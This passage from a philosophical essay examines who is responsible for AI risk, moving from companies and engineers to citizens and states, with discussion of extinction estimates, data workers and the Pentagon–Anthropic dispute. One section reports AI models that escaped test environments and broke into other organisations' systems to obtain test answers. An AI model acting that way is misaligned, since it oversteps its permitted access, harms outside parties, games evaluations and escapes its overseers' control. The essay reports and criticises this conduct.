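Sven Ove Hansson makes a more promising proposal in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*. He argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving passes this test because most people endangered by traffic also benefit from roads, but it is unclear whether frontier AI does. According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, two billion people have no internet access. They would suffer as much as anyone in a global catastrophe but may get little from the technology in the meantime.

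Compensation can sometimes make up for this kind of unfairness. Endörfer argues that it often offers a compromise when banning a very useful activity would sacrifice too much. A company could at least partly compensate the claimants in the benefits case, but nobody could compensate anyone for human extinction.

Contractualists, who hold that people must be able to justify their acts to each person affected, disagree about when to ask for the justification. Before the outcome is known, a woman with an incurable disease might accept a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in return for a good chance of a cure, while a healthy twenty-year-old might not, and the company would need to justify the risk to both. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the possibility of judging a risk instead from the standpoint of those it actually harms. This standard is stricter, and the paper grants that it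 seems to forbid many valuable activities.

Consent would settle the question if companies could get it. Häggström points out that if everyone had a veto, no project affecting many people could go ahead, while any weaker requirement would put some people at risk without their agreement. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in 2025 that neither condition held. Even an ideal American election would leave out most of the people at risk, because they live in other countries.

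### Can the benefits justify a risk to everyone?

Häggström sees a precedent for risking all life on Earth in the first atomic bomb test. Before the Manhattan Project ran the test, some uncertainty remained about whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Three physicists studied the question and found this very unlikely, but they called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support. The project went ahead with the test, called Trinity, in July 1945. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's release of its model GPT-4. In its 2023 report on the model, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" replicating and gathering resources by itself, and that the risks needed further research.

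Häggström does not discuss a weakness in the comparison. He dates the physicists' report to 1946, after the test, so its wording is only indirect evidence of what those in charge believed beforehand. But the case does show that taking a risk can be wrong even if the feared outcome was never possible. Physicists now know that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere, so if the test was wrong, it was because the people in charge did not know this. They could at least calculate the danger from established physics. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a very capable system will behave, and they face the question again with each new model.

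Delay can also lead to deaths. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh tell how a family of London barber-surgeons developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died in difficult births. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. The belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They think people probably also have a claim to protection from its risks, so this isn't an argument for haste. If companies honoured the claim to benefit, they would come closer to meeting Hansson's condition of a fair system.

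Whether the cost of delay outweighs the danger depends on how large the danger is. Suppose that advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, a figure invented for illustration. A two-year delay would cost 20 million lives. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

20 million / 8 billion = 0.25 percentage points.

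Someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent could reasonably hope for a reduction of that size if rivals did not use the time to catch up. At an estimate of one in a million, the reduction would be impossible because the whole danger is smaller than the required reduction.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2023 that he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction, because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström reports this view and warns against applying the limit to each model separately. If every release carried its own 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The total risk would grow more slowly if the models shared a flaw, since surviving one release would then be evidence that the next was safe. Even so, a company that judges only its own latest product will underestimate the danger the industry creates.

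### What the companies knew

In September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest, senior researchers at Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill everyone. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, added that the more senior employees are generally more worried.

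Spread evenly over the decade, Hubinger's 10 per cent comes to about 1 per cent a year. This is like repeating the taxi driver's jump every year with everyone in the world at risk. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but Häggström hesitates to condemn it on that basis alone, because decision theorists dispute whether to multiply tiny probabilities by vast losses. A 10 per cent risk is not tiny, and it amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

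These estimates are personal judgements, and Axios calls the warnings impossible to validate. Critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favours them over smaller rivals. But the concern is shared well beyond the companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI. Even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5 per cent for every kind and above 10 per cent for five of them. These figures do not confirm Hubinger's, since a catastrophe need not mean extinction, but they make it hard to dismiss the whole subject as marketing.

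By then the companies had also lost control of their models on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a security test had escaped their closed environment and broken into another company's systems to find the test's answers. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), a misunderstanding with a contractor had left Anthropic's models connected to the internet. The earliest break-in happened in April, and nobody at Anthropic noticed it until July. Anthropic says it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day it found signs of the problem, and told its contractor and the affected organisations four days later.

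These failures support Häggström's point, made a year earlier, that testing a model before release is not automatically safe, because staff must run the model to test it. After July, neither company could reasonably claim it had no warning that its models might act outside a test, or that its staff might fail to notice. The failures don't show that extinction is likely. The companies had removed some of the usual safeguards for the tests, and human error explains much of what happened at Anthropic.

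### Doubts about the danger

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport says he does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He describes such an agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next step and then carries it out. He thinks these models' abilities are too uneven and limited to threaten humanity's survival. This is a judgement about where progress will stop, but Axios reports that insiders see the technology improving faster than they had thought possible.

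Newport nevertheless condemns the companies. He thinks they are reckless to give agents hacking tools, remove the safeguards and let the agents run unsupervised for days. He also thinks they could stop with almost no loss of revenue, which may be optimistic, since an agent that can work alone for days is worth a lot to customers. If Newport is right, the companies are imposing a serious and unnecessary risk on the public, even though there is no danger of human extinction.

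He is also angry that the researchers carry on while believing their work may kill everyone. A driver who thinks a jump has a 10 per cent chance of killing his passengers acts badly if he jumps, even if the jump is in fact safe. The researchers could reply that the driver has an easy alternative, whereas they expect less careful companies to build the technology if theirs stops. Their defence is then the race argument, which depends on uncertain predictions about what rivals would do.

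*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects to how people argue about extinction from AI. It argues that the chance of an unprecedented event can't be measured like a coin's chance of landing heads, so a survey of experts collects only opinions. Once a calculation includes extinction and the loss of all the generations that might have lived, no violation of anyone's rights today can outweigh that loss. The paper adds that this suits the companies, because talk of a distant catastrophe doesn't threaten their profits, while action on present harms would.

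Their criticism of false precision is strong against any argument that depends on the danger being 10 per cent rather than 3 per cent, but it does not show that the danger is small. The case against the companies does not need to appeal to future generations either. Häggström calls that appeal an impractical detour when the people at risk include everyone now alive. Even if a focus on extinction distracts campaigners, extinction could still be a real risk that companies have no right to impose. But Müller and Spielkamp are right that people who reject every estimate of extinction risk still have to consider what the industry is doing now.

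### Data workers, power and public discussion

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, begins with those present harms. In her view, being responsible means owing the people affected by one's actions reasons they can understand and examine. She combines Young's model with the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel's idea that everyone who takes part in human communication is co-responsible for finding shared problems, bringing them into public discussion, helping to solve them, and making sure someone is assigned to deal with each one. This co-responsibility underlies individual accountability and does not replace it.

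Buddeberg takes her account of data workers from *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant. Workers in East Africa and South-East Asia label the data that companies use to train AI. Many have very short contracts, long hours, constant surveillance and pay at or below subsistence level. Their conditions closely resemble those of Young's garment workers. But unlike shoppers, who know that someone sewed their shirts, few users of AI know this work exists, and Buddeberg says companies deliberately obscure it. She also notes that most people in rich countries could easily buy fewer clothes, but can now hardly avoid AI.

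Buddeberg also worries about power and war. A few companies, most of them American, control the computing power and, through social media, a growing part of public discussion. Armies increasingly use AI, and nothing guarantees that the right people will keep control of it. As in the nuclear arms race, each side feels forced to acquire what the other might use. Buddeberg wants the public to discuss which systems nobody should build, and she wants laws to slow development so that people do not lose control of it.

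Much of this argument holds whatever the chance of extinction. Its difficulty is that the public is supposed to restrain the companies through a discussion that the companies partly control. Buddeberg acknowledges this and replies that the duty to fight injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success. That may be true, but people who accept the duty still need to know which kinds of action might work.

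Buddeberg says little about the duties of investors or engineers. She includes investors among those whose hopes of profit drive the industry, but does not ask what a shareholder should do about it. In one example, she treats a developer as liable for overlooking the risk of racial discrimination. The other employees she discusses are mainly data and warehouse workers, whom she expects to lead the resistance. Yet an engineer may know test results that the public needs, and a fund manager can question a board that would ignore a citizen. Apel's idea could easily extend to both, because people with information that others lack have more to contribute to the discussion. Buddeberg does not develop this, so she does not say what an engineer should do if a contract forbids speaking out or if the details would help criminals.

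### Pure, avoidable or deliberate?

McKeown's three types of structural injustice help show who might be to blame. In her chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?*, she calls an injustice pure only if nobody intended it, nobody could have foreseen it and no agent can remedy it. She doubts that any real case qualifies. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies her scheme to the standard tests AI developers use to compare models, which favour rich laboratories and Western knowledge. The paper classes this injustice as avoidable because, although most researchers mean well and nobody designed the whole system, people can now foresee the harm and the leading companies have the power to reduce it.

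The same reasoning gives the following results for the cases discussed here.

| Case | Most plausible type | Why | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data labour | Avoidable, and deliberate in part | Rich companies could pay for better conditions, and Buddeberg says they hide the work | It would be less deliberate if contractors had misled the companies about conditions |
| Market concentration | Avoidable | The cost of computing favours large firms, but governments can tax and regulate them | It would be deliberate if the leading firms sought rules in order to keep rivals out |
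| Race to superintelligence | Avoidable | Nobody wants a catastrophe, but people can foresee the danger, and a few companies and governments could agree to slow down | It would be closer to pure if no agreement were possible, and deliberate if companies blocked one for profit |

The race fits Young's definition awkwardly, because the definition requires some people to gain power or opportunity while others are under threat, and extinction would kill the executives too. But a few people already decide how much danger everyone else must face, and they stand to take a large share of the profits if all goes well. This inequality looks like domination even if no catastrophe comes, though it would matter much less if the danger turned out to be negligible.

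A company that cannot end the race alone could still be to blame for refusing to seek an agreement, and a government could be to blame if it had the power to arrange one and did not try.

### When reasonable people disagree about the risk

If the race were a pure structural injustice, nobody would be to blame for it, and participants would have only Young's forward-looking duty to help change it. If it is avoidable or deliberate, the powerful agents who fail to end it are to blame, and people who knowingly help them may be complicit. Much therefore depends on how dangerous the race is. Informed people disagree about that, and the theories differ in how they account for the disagreement.

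Under List's conditions for group responsibility, whether a company is to blame depends partly on how it made its decision. A board that studied the evidence, listened to objections and judged the danger small might be mistaken without being to blame. Its decision would be much harder to justify if its own senior researchers had told it that the danger was above 10 per cent. Kutz's principle is less helpful here because it can be used to show that an engineer shares in what her company does, but not whether the company is doing wrong, which is the point in dispute.

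Lepora and Goodin's account may excuse an engineer who makes an honest mistake about the danger, like the careful researcher in the benefits case. A colleague who does the same work but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction lacks that excuse, and would have to argue that her work does enough good to justify her contribution. The account therefore seems to penalise the person who takes the danger more seriously, but it gives nobody a reason to avoid the question, because wilful ignorance is no excuse either.

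On Jaspers's view, citizens may have to pay for a disaster that their government helped to cause, whether or not they took the warnings seriously. Young's forward-looking duty also applies despite much of the disagreement about how dangerous the technology is. People who put the danger at 1 per cent and people who put it at 20 per cent can agree that a company should not settle the question alone, and can support independent tests and clear rules about who pays for harm. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, also by Hansson, gives them another reason, which is that experts make mistakes, and for everyone else this possibility may be a large part of the risk. In aviation and medicine, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability help to protect a public that cannot check the experts' work. The survey of 272 experts found that comparable protections for AI are only beginning or do not exist.

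Some wrongs would remain even if AI posed no risk of extinction. A company is already doing wrong if it keeps using contractors that it knows mistreat data workers, or if it carelessly lets its models break into other people's computers. Employees who knowingly help with either may be complicit now, whatever they think about superintelligence.

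## Are citizens answerable for what their state does or allows?

The government in the benefits case bought the agent and used it to stop people's payments, so it will probably owe them compensation. Suppose the bill comes to $600 million in a country of 30 million adults, or $20 each. One of these adults marched against the contract, another has never voted, and a third supported the government because it promised to clear the backlog cheaply. Across the border, a military ruler who bought the same agent without asking anyone is raising taxes to pay for similar damage. Philosophers disagree about whether the dissenter, the non-voter, the supporter and the ruler's subjects should pay, and whether any of them is to blame.

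### Acting in the citizens' name

The political theorist Anna Stilz thinks the dissenter should pay because the government acted in her name. People need a common authority to settle what their rights are and to protect them. On Stilz's view, citizens authorise a democratic state that does this, even if they dislike some of its decisions. A client likewise has to honour a deal her lawyer signs for her, even if she hoped for a better one. When the state does wrong, its citizens acquire what Stilz calls task responsibility, a form of remedial liability. The military ruler's subjects have not authorised him, so they owe nothing on this ground.

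*Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action* rejects the assumption about authorisation and political obligation on which Stilz's argument rests. One reason to doubt the assumption is that a tourist has to obey the traffic laws of the country she is visiting, though that country does not act in her name. The paper also calls the argument redundant unless the state lets citizens choose whether to compensate the victims, presumably because citizens have to pay a compulsory tax with or without the argument. But a government deciding whether to impose the tax still needs a reason to make its citizens bear the cost.

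*Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012) argues that Stilz's theory could work only for state actions that are unjustified but excusable, and that her main example, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was not one of these. If so, the dissenter would have to help pay for an honest mistake about the agent but not for a deliberate cover-up, and the victims of the worst wrongs would have the weakest claim on citizens.

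### Contributing through the vote

Eric Beerbohm argues in *In Our Name* (2012) that citizens of a democracy bear some moral responsibility for its injustices because they help to cause them. One vote almost never decides an election, but it changes the margin, and a larger margin may let a president claim a mandate. Citizens who deliberately act together to bring about an injustice are co-principals in it. More often, citizens are accessories because they elect representatives who then act unjustly. Voting for the losing side does not completely clear them, since they still support and benefit from the state's institutions. Not voting is no better, because people can also become accessories by failing to reform unjust institutions or by not bothering to notice the injustice.

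Beerbohm wants citizens to reduce their "complicity footprint", mainly by working out principles of justice good enough to judge candidates by. But people who track their own footprint may come to care more about their innocence than about the victims.

A more serious difficulty is that voters choose a candidate before most decisions come up, and see little of what the winner does in committee rooms. Someone who voted for the government because of its tax plans, without having heard of the benefits contract, seems barely to have contributed to it. Beerbohm's view is more convincing when voters re-elect a government whose conduct they already know. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) raises a case of this kind, objecting that Young's social connection model plays down the culpability of Americans, as a political collective, for re-electing George W. Bush during the Iraq war.

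### Paying without blame

*Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?* (Pasternak 2021) argues that citizens can owe a share of the cost even if they are not to blame. Pasternak adapts Kutz's idea that people act together when each intends to do her part. Citizens who pay taxes, obey the law and vote help the state make and carry out decisions. They therefore take part in its policies, including those they oppose. According to Schwenkenbecher's *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, polls in 2003 found that more than 90 per cent of Spaniards rejected their government's decision to join the Iraq war. On Pasternak's theory, Spain could still charge nearly all of them for compensation, as well as for the war itself.

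The theory applies to a citizen only if she takes part knowingly and her participation is genuine, meaning that she would continue even if she could stop without an unreasonable burden. It is also a fallback. Collins, reviewing Pasternak's book, explains that a state should first divide the cost according to blame, if it can, and then consider other grounds, such as who benefited from the wrong. It should charge genuine participants equally only if none of these applies. Pasternak thinks dividing the cost by blame is almost never practical, partly because there are unlikely to be enough blameworthy people to cover it.

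It still seems strange to treat the dissenter as one of the contract's authors when she used every means the state gave her to stop it. She may accept her part in the state only if it respects certain limits, and she may have marched to keep it within them. Pasternak answers that anyone who accepts a political authority knows it will sometimes decide against her. This is persuasive when the state makes a bad purchase, but less so when it adopts a policy so wrong that the dissenter would give up her citizenship over it if she could.

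Critics also doubt that anyone can tell who the genuine participants are. Pasternak relies on surveys that ask people how attached they feel to their country, and she concludes that most citizens of democracies qualify. But Collins points out that someone may feel strongly attached to a country and still leave if she could, because she sees the attachment as fate rather than choice. Schwenkenbecher adds that the test could exempt the wrong people, such as a career criminal who lives off other people's cooperation and has no intention of contributing to the state. It could also exempt members of the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group, who felt deeply alienated from the state although most of them came from the middle class.

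Another objection is that how the state treats people matters more than how they feel about it. Suppose one of the disabled claimants loves her country and a rich man despises it. Pasternak's theory seems to charge the claimant and exempt the rich man. Pasternak accepts that equal charges infringe the rights of oppressed minorities who feel no real part in the state, such as many African Americans, but thinks the infringement can be justified. Collins is less sure that it can, and notes that the charges are seldom equal. If the government paid the $600 million by cutting public services, the people who rely on those services would lose most. In the benefits case, the claimants could end up paying for much of their own compensation.

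The duty to pay could instead be based on fair play, the principle that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme should bear a fair share of its costs. A state cannot function unless it honours its debts from one government to the next, and nearly everyone gains from living in a state that functions. The rich man therefore owes a large share whatever he thinks of his country, and the claimant owes little or nothing. However, nobody can easily refuse the benefits of policing or roads, so it is not obvious that receiving them creates a debt. Even so, fair play is a better basis for a tax than people's feelings, because officials can measure income and services much more easily than they can measure sincerity.

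### Blaming all citizens, or almost none

Hobden (2015), in *States, citizens, and global injustice*, goes further than Pasternak and argues that the citizens of a liberal Western democracy can be morally responsible, as a collective, for its unjust acts. They endorse democracy, influence what the state does, benefit from it, and are uniquely placed to hold it to account. Others may therefore blame them collectively, expect an apology and, within limits, punish them. Each citizen's share of the repair depends on what she can contribute, how much she influenced the injustice, and how much she gained from it.

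Stilz replies in a later essay, *Are citizens responsible for global wrongs?* (2023), that collective culpability is hard to make sense of and that we should look instead at what individuals contributed. Chan objects that Hobden adjusts the burden of repair to people's circumstances but still makes marginalised citizens equally part of the collective that others may blame. The disabled claimants would then share the blame for stopping their own payments.

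Hobden's view also has trouble meeting List's conditions for blaming a group. Electing a government does not give citizens a common judgement about a benefits contract. Hobden could compare these citizens to Held's bystanders, who can be at fault for failing to organise. That would be a reasonable complaint against citizens who ignored the contract, but not against the dissenter, who did try to organise.

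In *Not in Their Name* (2019), the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith argues that most citizens are not to blame for what the state does because they are not part of it. She takes the state to be its institutions and the people who work for them, about 300,000 people in Australia. In her view, a group can be guilty only if it can reach its own judgements and keep them consistent. If all citizens belonged to the state and decided its policies by referendum, the state would have to follow each majority vote, even when the results contradicted one another. If citizens shared only a vague commitment to something like the rule of law, that would not commit them to any particular policy. Lawford-Smith therefore blames officials, in proportion to their role and influence.

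This seems to make a post office clerk part of the state that wrongly stopped the payments, though she has hardly more say over benefits than any taxpayer. Lawford-Smith replies that the clerk chose to work for the state, while citizens usually have no choice about belonging to it. Arendt thought nearly the opposite, that people bear political responsibility precisely because they cannot leave. The two views are compatible if Lawford-Smith means blame and Arendt means a burden that does not involve blame.

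In *We the People*, Stephanie Collins and Lawford-Smith disagree about whether voters and institutions together usually make up a democratic state. They agree that the answer depends on how much discretion officials have and how far citizens deliberate together instead of just voting, and that by this test the Swiss people are the Swiss state. Even so, being part of an agent that does wrong is not enough for blame, because a person may have an excuse.

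| View | Dissenter | Non-voter | Supporter | Ruler's subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stilz's authorisation | Helps to pay | Helps to pay | Helps to pay | Owes nothing |
| Beerbohm | Minor accessory, who can offset some of it by protest | Accessory through inaction | Accessory, or co-principal if she sought the injustice | Has no democratic role to answer for |
| Pasternak | Pays | Pays if she knowingly and genuinely takes part | Pays | Usually owes nothing |
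| Fair play | Pays according to benefits | The same | The same | Pays little if the state does little for her |
| Hobden | Shares the collective blame, may owe less repair | Shares the blame | Shares the blame, may owe more repair | Outside the theory |
| Lawford-Smith | Not culpable | Not culpable | Not culpable | Not culpable unless she works for the state |

The supporter is the hardest case for Lawford-Smith. If she knew that the agent would wrongly stop payments and voted for it because she wanted to save money, she seems to have done something wrong, whether or not she belongs to the state. Lawford-Smith holds that such a voter is complicit only if her vote made a difference. Lepora and Goodin's account is more plausible here because it also covers acts that might have made a difference. On their account, the supporter can be to blame for her vote without the non-voter or the dissenter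 sharing that blame.

### Building, buying and failing to regulate

A state can expose people to a risky technology by building it, buying it, or failing to regulate the companies that build it. When a state builds a weapon, its officials make the decisions and fund them from its budget, so the state is plainly the author. Citizens may still say they knew nothing about it, since projects like the Manhattan Project are secret. Schwenkenbecher explains that Pasternak distinguishes shallow secrets, which citizens could in principle accept as part of the state's work, from deep secrets, which hide activities they could not accept. People know that a country at war develops secret weapons, so the atomic bomb was arguably a shallow secret. A hidden programme to spy on the whole population would be a deep one, and citizens would not count as its authors.

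A state is answerable for how it uses the technology it buys. In the benefits case, the company's deception does not fully excuse the state, which had a duty to check the agent before relying on it and to notice when claimants began to lose their homes.

Permitting a private company's risk is less like going to war, where the state's own forces do the killing. When a government lets a company train a dangerous model, the company creates the danger, and the state's fault is failing to prevent it. That can still be a serious fault, since protecting people is one of a state's main jobs, but only if the government had the power to reduce the danger and some reason to know about it. The American government has both, because the leading companies are in the United States and their own researchers spoke publicly about the danger in 2026. A small country without a leading AI company can regulate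 what firms sell there, but it has little control over what they train in California.

The difference between what a state does and what it allows can make citizens less answerable in one way and more in another. Collins and Lawford-Smith ask who chooses the options a state considers, as well as who chooses among them. If a law on AI never comes up for debate, it is hard to say that the citizens decided against one. But a failure to regulate may last through several elections, while a president can order a bombing before any voter has a chance to object. Citizens therefore contribute less directly to a danger their state allows, but have a weaker excuse if they knew about it for years and did nothing.

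The order of payment should also be different. The state owes compensation after an unjust war, but after an AI disaster the company should pay first, and taxpayers should pay for the state's own neglect and for whatever the company cannot cover. Otherwise citizens would be insuring the company's owners, who keep the profits when nothing goes wrong.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government and Anthropic disagreed about what limits a state should accept when it buys AI. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* recounts that in February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked the company to drop its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the company refused. The military had already used Claude in classified systems, and reportedly in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan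 leader Nicolás Maduro.

In March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let it forbid its contractors to use the company's products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes how the courts then reached opposite conclusions. In August a federal court in California found one designation invalid under its statute and an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking out. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. It accepted that Claude was "subject to manipulation" because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version after deployment.

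The appeals court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November,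 and the September ruling remained in force.

None of this settles what American citizens have to answer for. The judges had to decide whether the law allowed the label, not whether the military should accept the limits. A government may also refuse a limit in a contract without intending to cross it. It can make a democratic argument for refusing, since voters can remove the politicians who oversee the military but not a company's chief executive. If citizens will have to bear the consequences of the military's mistakes, they have good reason to want elected officials to make the decisions. But this argument supports limits that Congress writes into law better than it supports having no limits, and it gives no reason to punish a supplier for declining the work.

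Suppose the military later used an autonomous weapon that killed civilians abroad. On Stilz's authorisation theory or Pasternak's, Americans who had protested against such weapons could still owe part of the compensation. Blame would depend more on what each person knew and did. Those who voted in 2024 could hardly have foreseen a dispute that began in February 2026. By the November 2026 congressional elections, anyone who followed the news could have asked candidates whether they would write Anthropic's two limits into law. Lawford-Smith would put the blame on Hegseth and the officials who carried out his decisions.

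Mass surveillance of Americans would be a different case, because the citizens who paid for it would also be its victims. If the government hid the surveillance, it would probably count as a deep secret, and Pasternak would not treat citizens as its authors. But they might find it harder to say they had no warning, since the government had openly refused to rule it out.

### Citizens in China

People in China, where companies also build advanced AI, may one day face similar questions. They cannot vote the Communist Party out, and the authorities censor what they read and punish many kinds of dissent. On Stilz's view, it is doubtful that they have authorised the state to act for them. Pasternak exempts the citizens of highly authoritarian states even when they take part in large numbers. Most Iraqis served or supported Saddam Hussein's state in some way when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but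 repression and propaganda gave them little chance to consider whether they wanted to.

China differs from Iraq in 1990, and Pasternak allows for differences between authoritarian states. According to Collins, Pasternak would accept equal charges in a non-democratic state if citizens participated widely, had good information and faced little repression. Many people in China would probably say they are proud to belong to their country, but Pasternak is wary of such answers. In one survey, every Qatari who responded claimed to feel part of Qatar. Collins wonders whether outsiders should ever declare that people throughout such a state are genuine participants, since Pasternak's theory is supposed to depend on how those people see their situation.

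Exempting ordinary citizens leaves open who should compensate the victims. If an AI system run by the Chinese state caused a disaster in another country, the victims would be at least as innocent as Chinese taxpayers. Pasternak would rather confiscate the assets of the people who control a repressive state. Collins reasonably asks why, if this is feasible at all, democracies should not do the same to their own leaders. But no group of officials could pay for a very large disaster. The least unfair way to raise the rest of the money may be a tax that falls mainly on those who have done well under the regime. The principle of fair play could justify such a tax whether or not anyone authorised the government.

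These exemptions apply only to what people owe as citizens. An engineer in Beijing who chooses a well-paid job on a system she knows to be dangerous may be complicit for the same reasons as an engineer in San Francisco. She has a stronger excuse if the authorities would punish her for refusing. The risk of punishment also excuses many Chinese citizens for saying nothing about their government's AI policy, while most Americans can criticise theirs much more safely.

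## How far must citizens go in speaking out or resisting?

Most Americans have some criticism of how their government handles AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In it, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said "about right" and 8 per cent said "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the reporters he could picture self-driving trucks taking his job but had no control over what happened.

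Theusch could learn what Congress is considering, correct a friend who gets the facts wrong, vote, write to his senators, cancel a subscription or join a march. He could also sit in the doorway of an AI company until the police took him away. Each step would probably require a greater sacrifice than the one before, and philosophers disagree about how many he has a duty to take.

The public does not support everything that protesters ask for. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults, who mostly wanted to slow AI down. Very few wanted to stop it, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. According to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries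 like China. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports a July 2023 poll of 1,001 people, obtained from a think tank that favours caution, in which 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. These polls asked different questions, so they cannot show a trend, but a majority in each favoured going more slowly or carefully, and none showed a majority for a ban.

### Learning the facts and objecting

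The philosopher Candice Delmas, who asks more of citizens than most, argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that they must gather information and deliberate as well as act, because injustice is often hidden. Theusch could spend an evening before an election finding out what the candidates would do about AI, though it would be absurd to expect him to study safety reports after a day's driving. He would have an excuse for not finding out if he were ill or if officials had hidden the facts, but not if he avoided the subject because he feared what he would learn.

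In *The Duty to Object*, Jennifer Lackey (2018) argues that people must also object to claims that are false, unwarranted or harmful. An objection, in her sense, is a statement that aims to correct the record, and making one can fulfil the duty even if nobody is likely to accept it. The duty is partly moral, since false claims can ruin lives, and partly epistemic, meaning that it rests on the value of true belief. If a colleague relies on a data set that I know is wrong, she can fairly resent my silence even if nothing practical depends on the data.

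Lackey compares the duty to object to falsehoods with the duty to give to charity, which philosophers call an imperfect duty because people have some choice about when and how to fulfill it. She doesn't ask people to object to every falsehood, which nobody could do. People also stop listening to someone who objects to everything, so it makes sense to save objections for when they matter.

How much a person must object depends partly on what others do. If three guests at a dinner have already corrected someone who said the benefits agent never made a mistake, a fourth can stay silent. If nobody has, the duty is more pressing. Lackey rejects the idea that each person need only do a fair share. Suppose two people pass a pond where two children are drowning. One rescues a child while the other just watches. The rescuer must still go back for the second child if she can do so easily.

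The duty to speak out also depends on a person's standing. Lackey cites an experiment in which Kevin Munger used automated Twitter accounts to rebuke people for racist abuse. People used significantly fewer slurs after a rebuke from an account that seemed to belong to a white man with many followers. A well-known computer scientist therefore has a stronger duty than Theusch to correct a senator's mistake about AI. A disabled claimant who fears for her payments has a weaker duty to speak up about the benefits agent, and no one should assume that her silence means she approves. *Silence and Objecting* (Lackey 2018) criticises the usual account of what we may infer from silence for overlooking people whom society systematically marginalises.

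Sometimes a person has no choice about when to object. Lackey imagines a cancer researcher who has tried a treatment for three years and found it ineffective and often harmful. When she hears a colleague praise it, she must object. Ordinary citizens are rarely in this position with AI, and many of their arguments about it concern forecasts. A citizen who puts the danger at 10 per cent cannot correct a friend who puts it at zero, but she can object if the friend says that no expert is worried, because that is false.

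### Voting, writing and withdrawing support

Voting is a clumsy way to express a view about AI, because a candidate's position on it comes with positions on everything else. Few people in the October poll thought either party was better at handling it. A letter to a representative can be about AI alone, but the writer has to decide whom to ask and what to ask for. The voters in the Fox News survey were split over who should oversee the technology, with 28 per cent choosing the industry itself, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress.

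The American writer Henry David Thoreau refused for years to pay a poll tax in protest at slavery and the war against Mexico, and in 1846 a constable took him to jail. In *On the Duty of Civil Disobedience* (1849), he called voting "a sort of gaming" and complained that the state's remedies take too long. He did not think that everyone must fight injustice. People may have other concerns, he wrote, as long as they give the wrong no practical support. He counted taxes as support, and mocked neighbours who said they would never march to Mexico but whose money paid for someone else to go.

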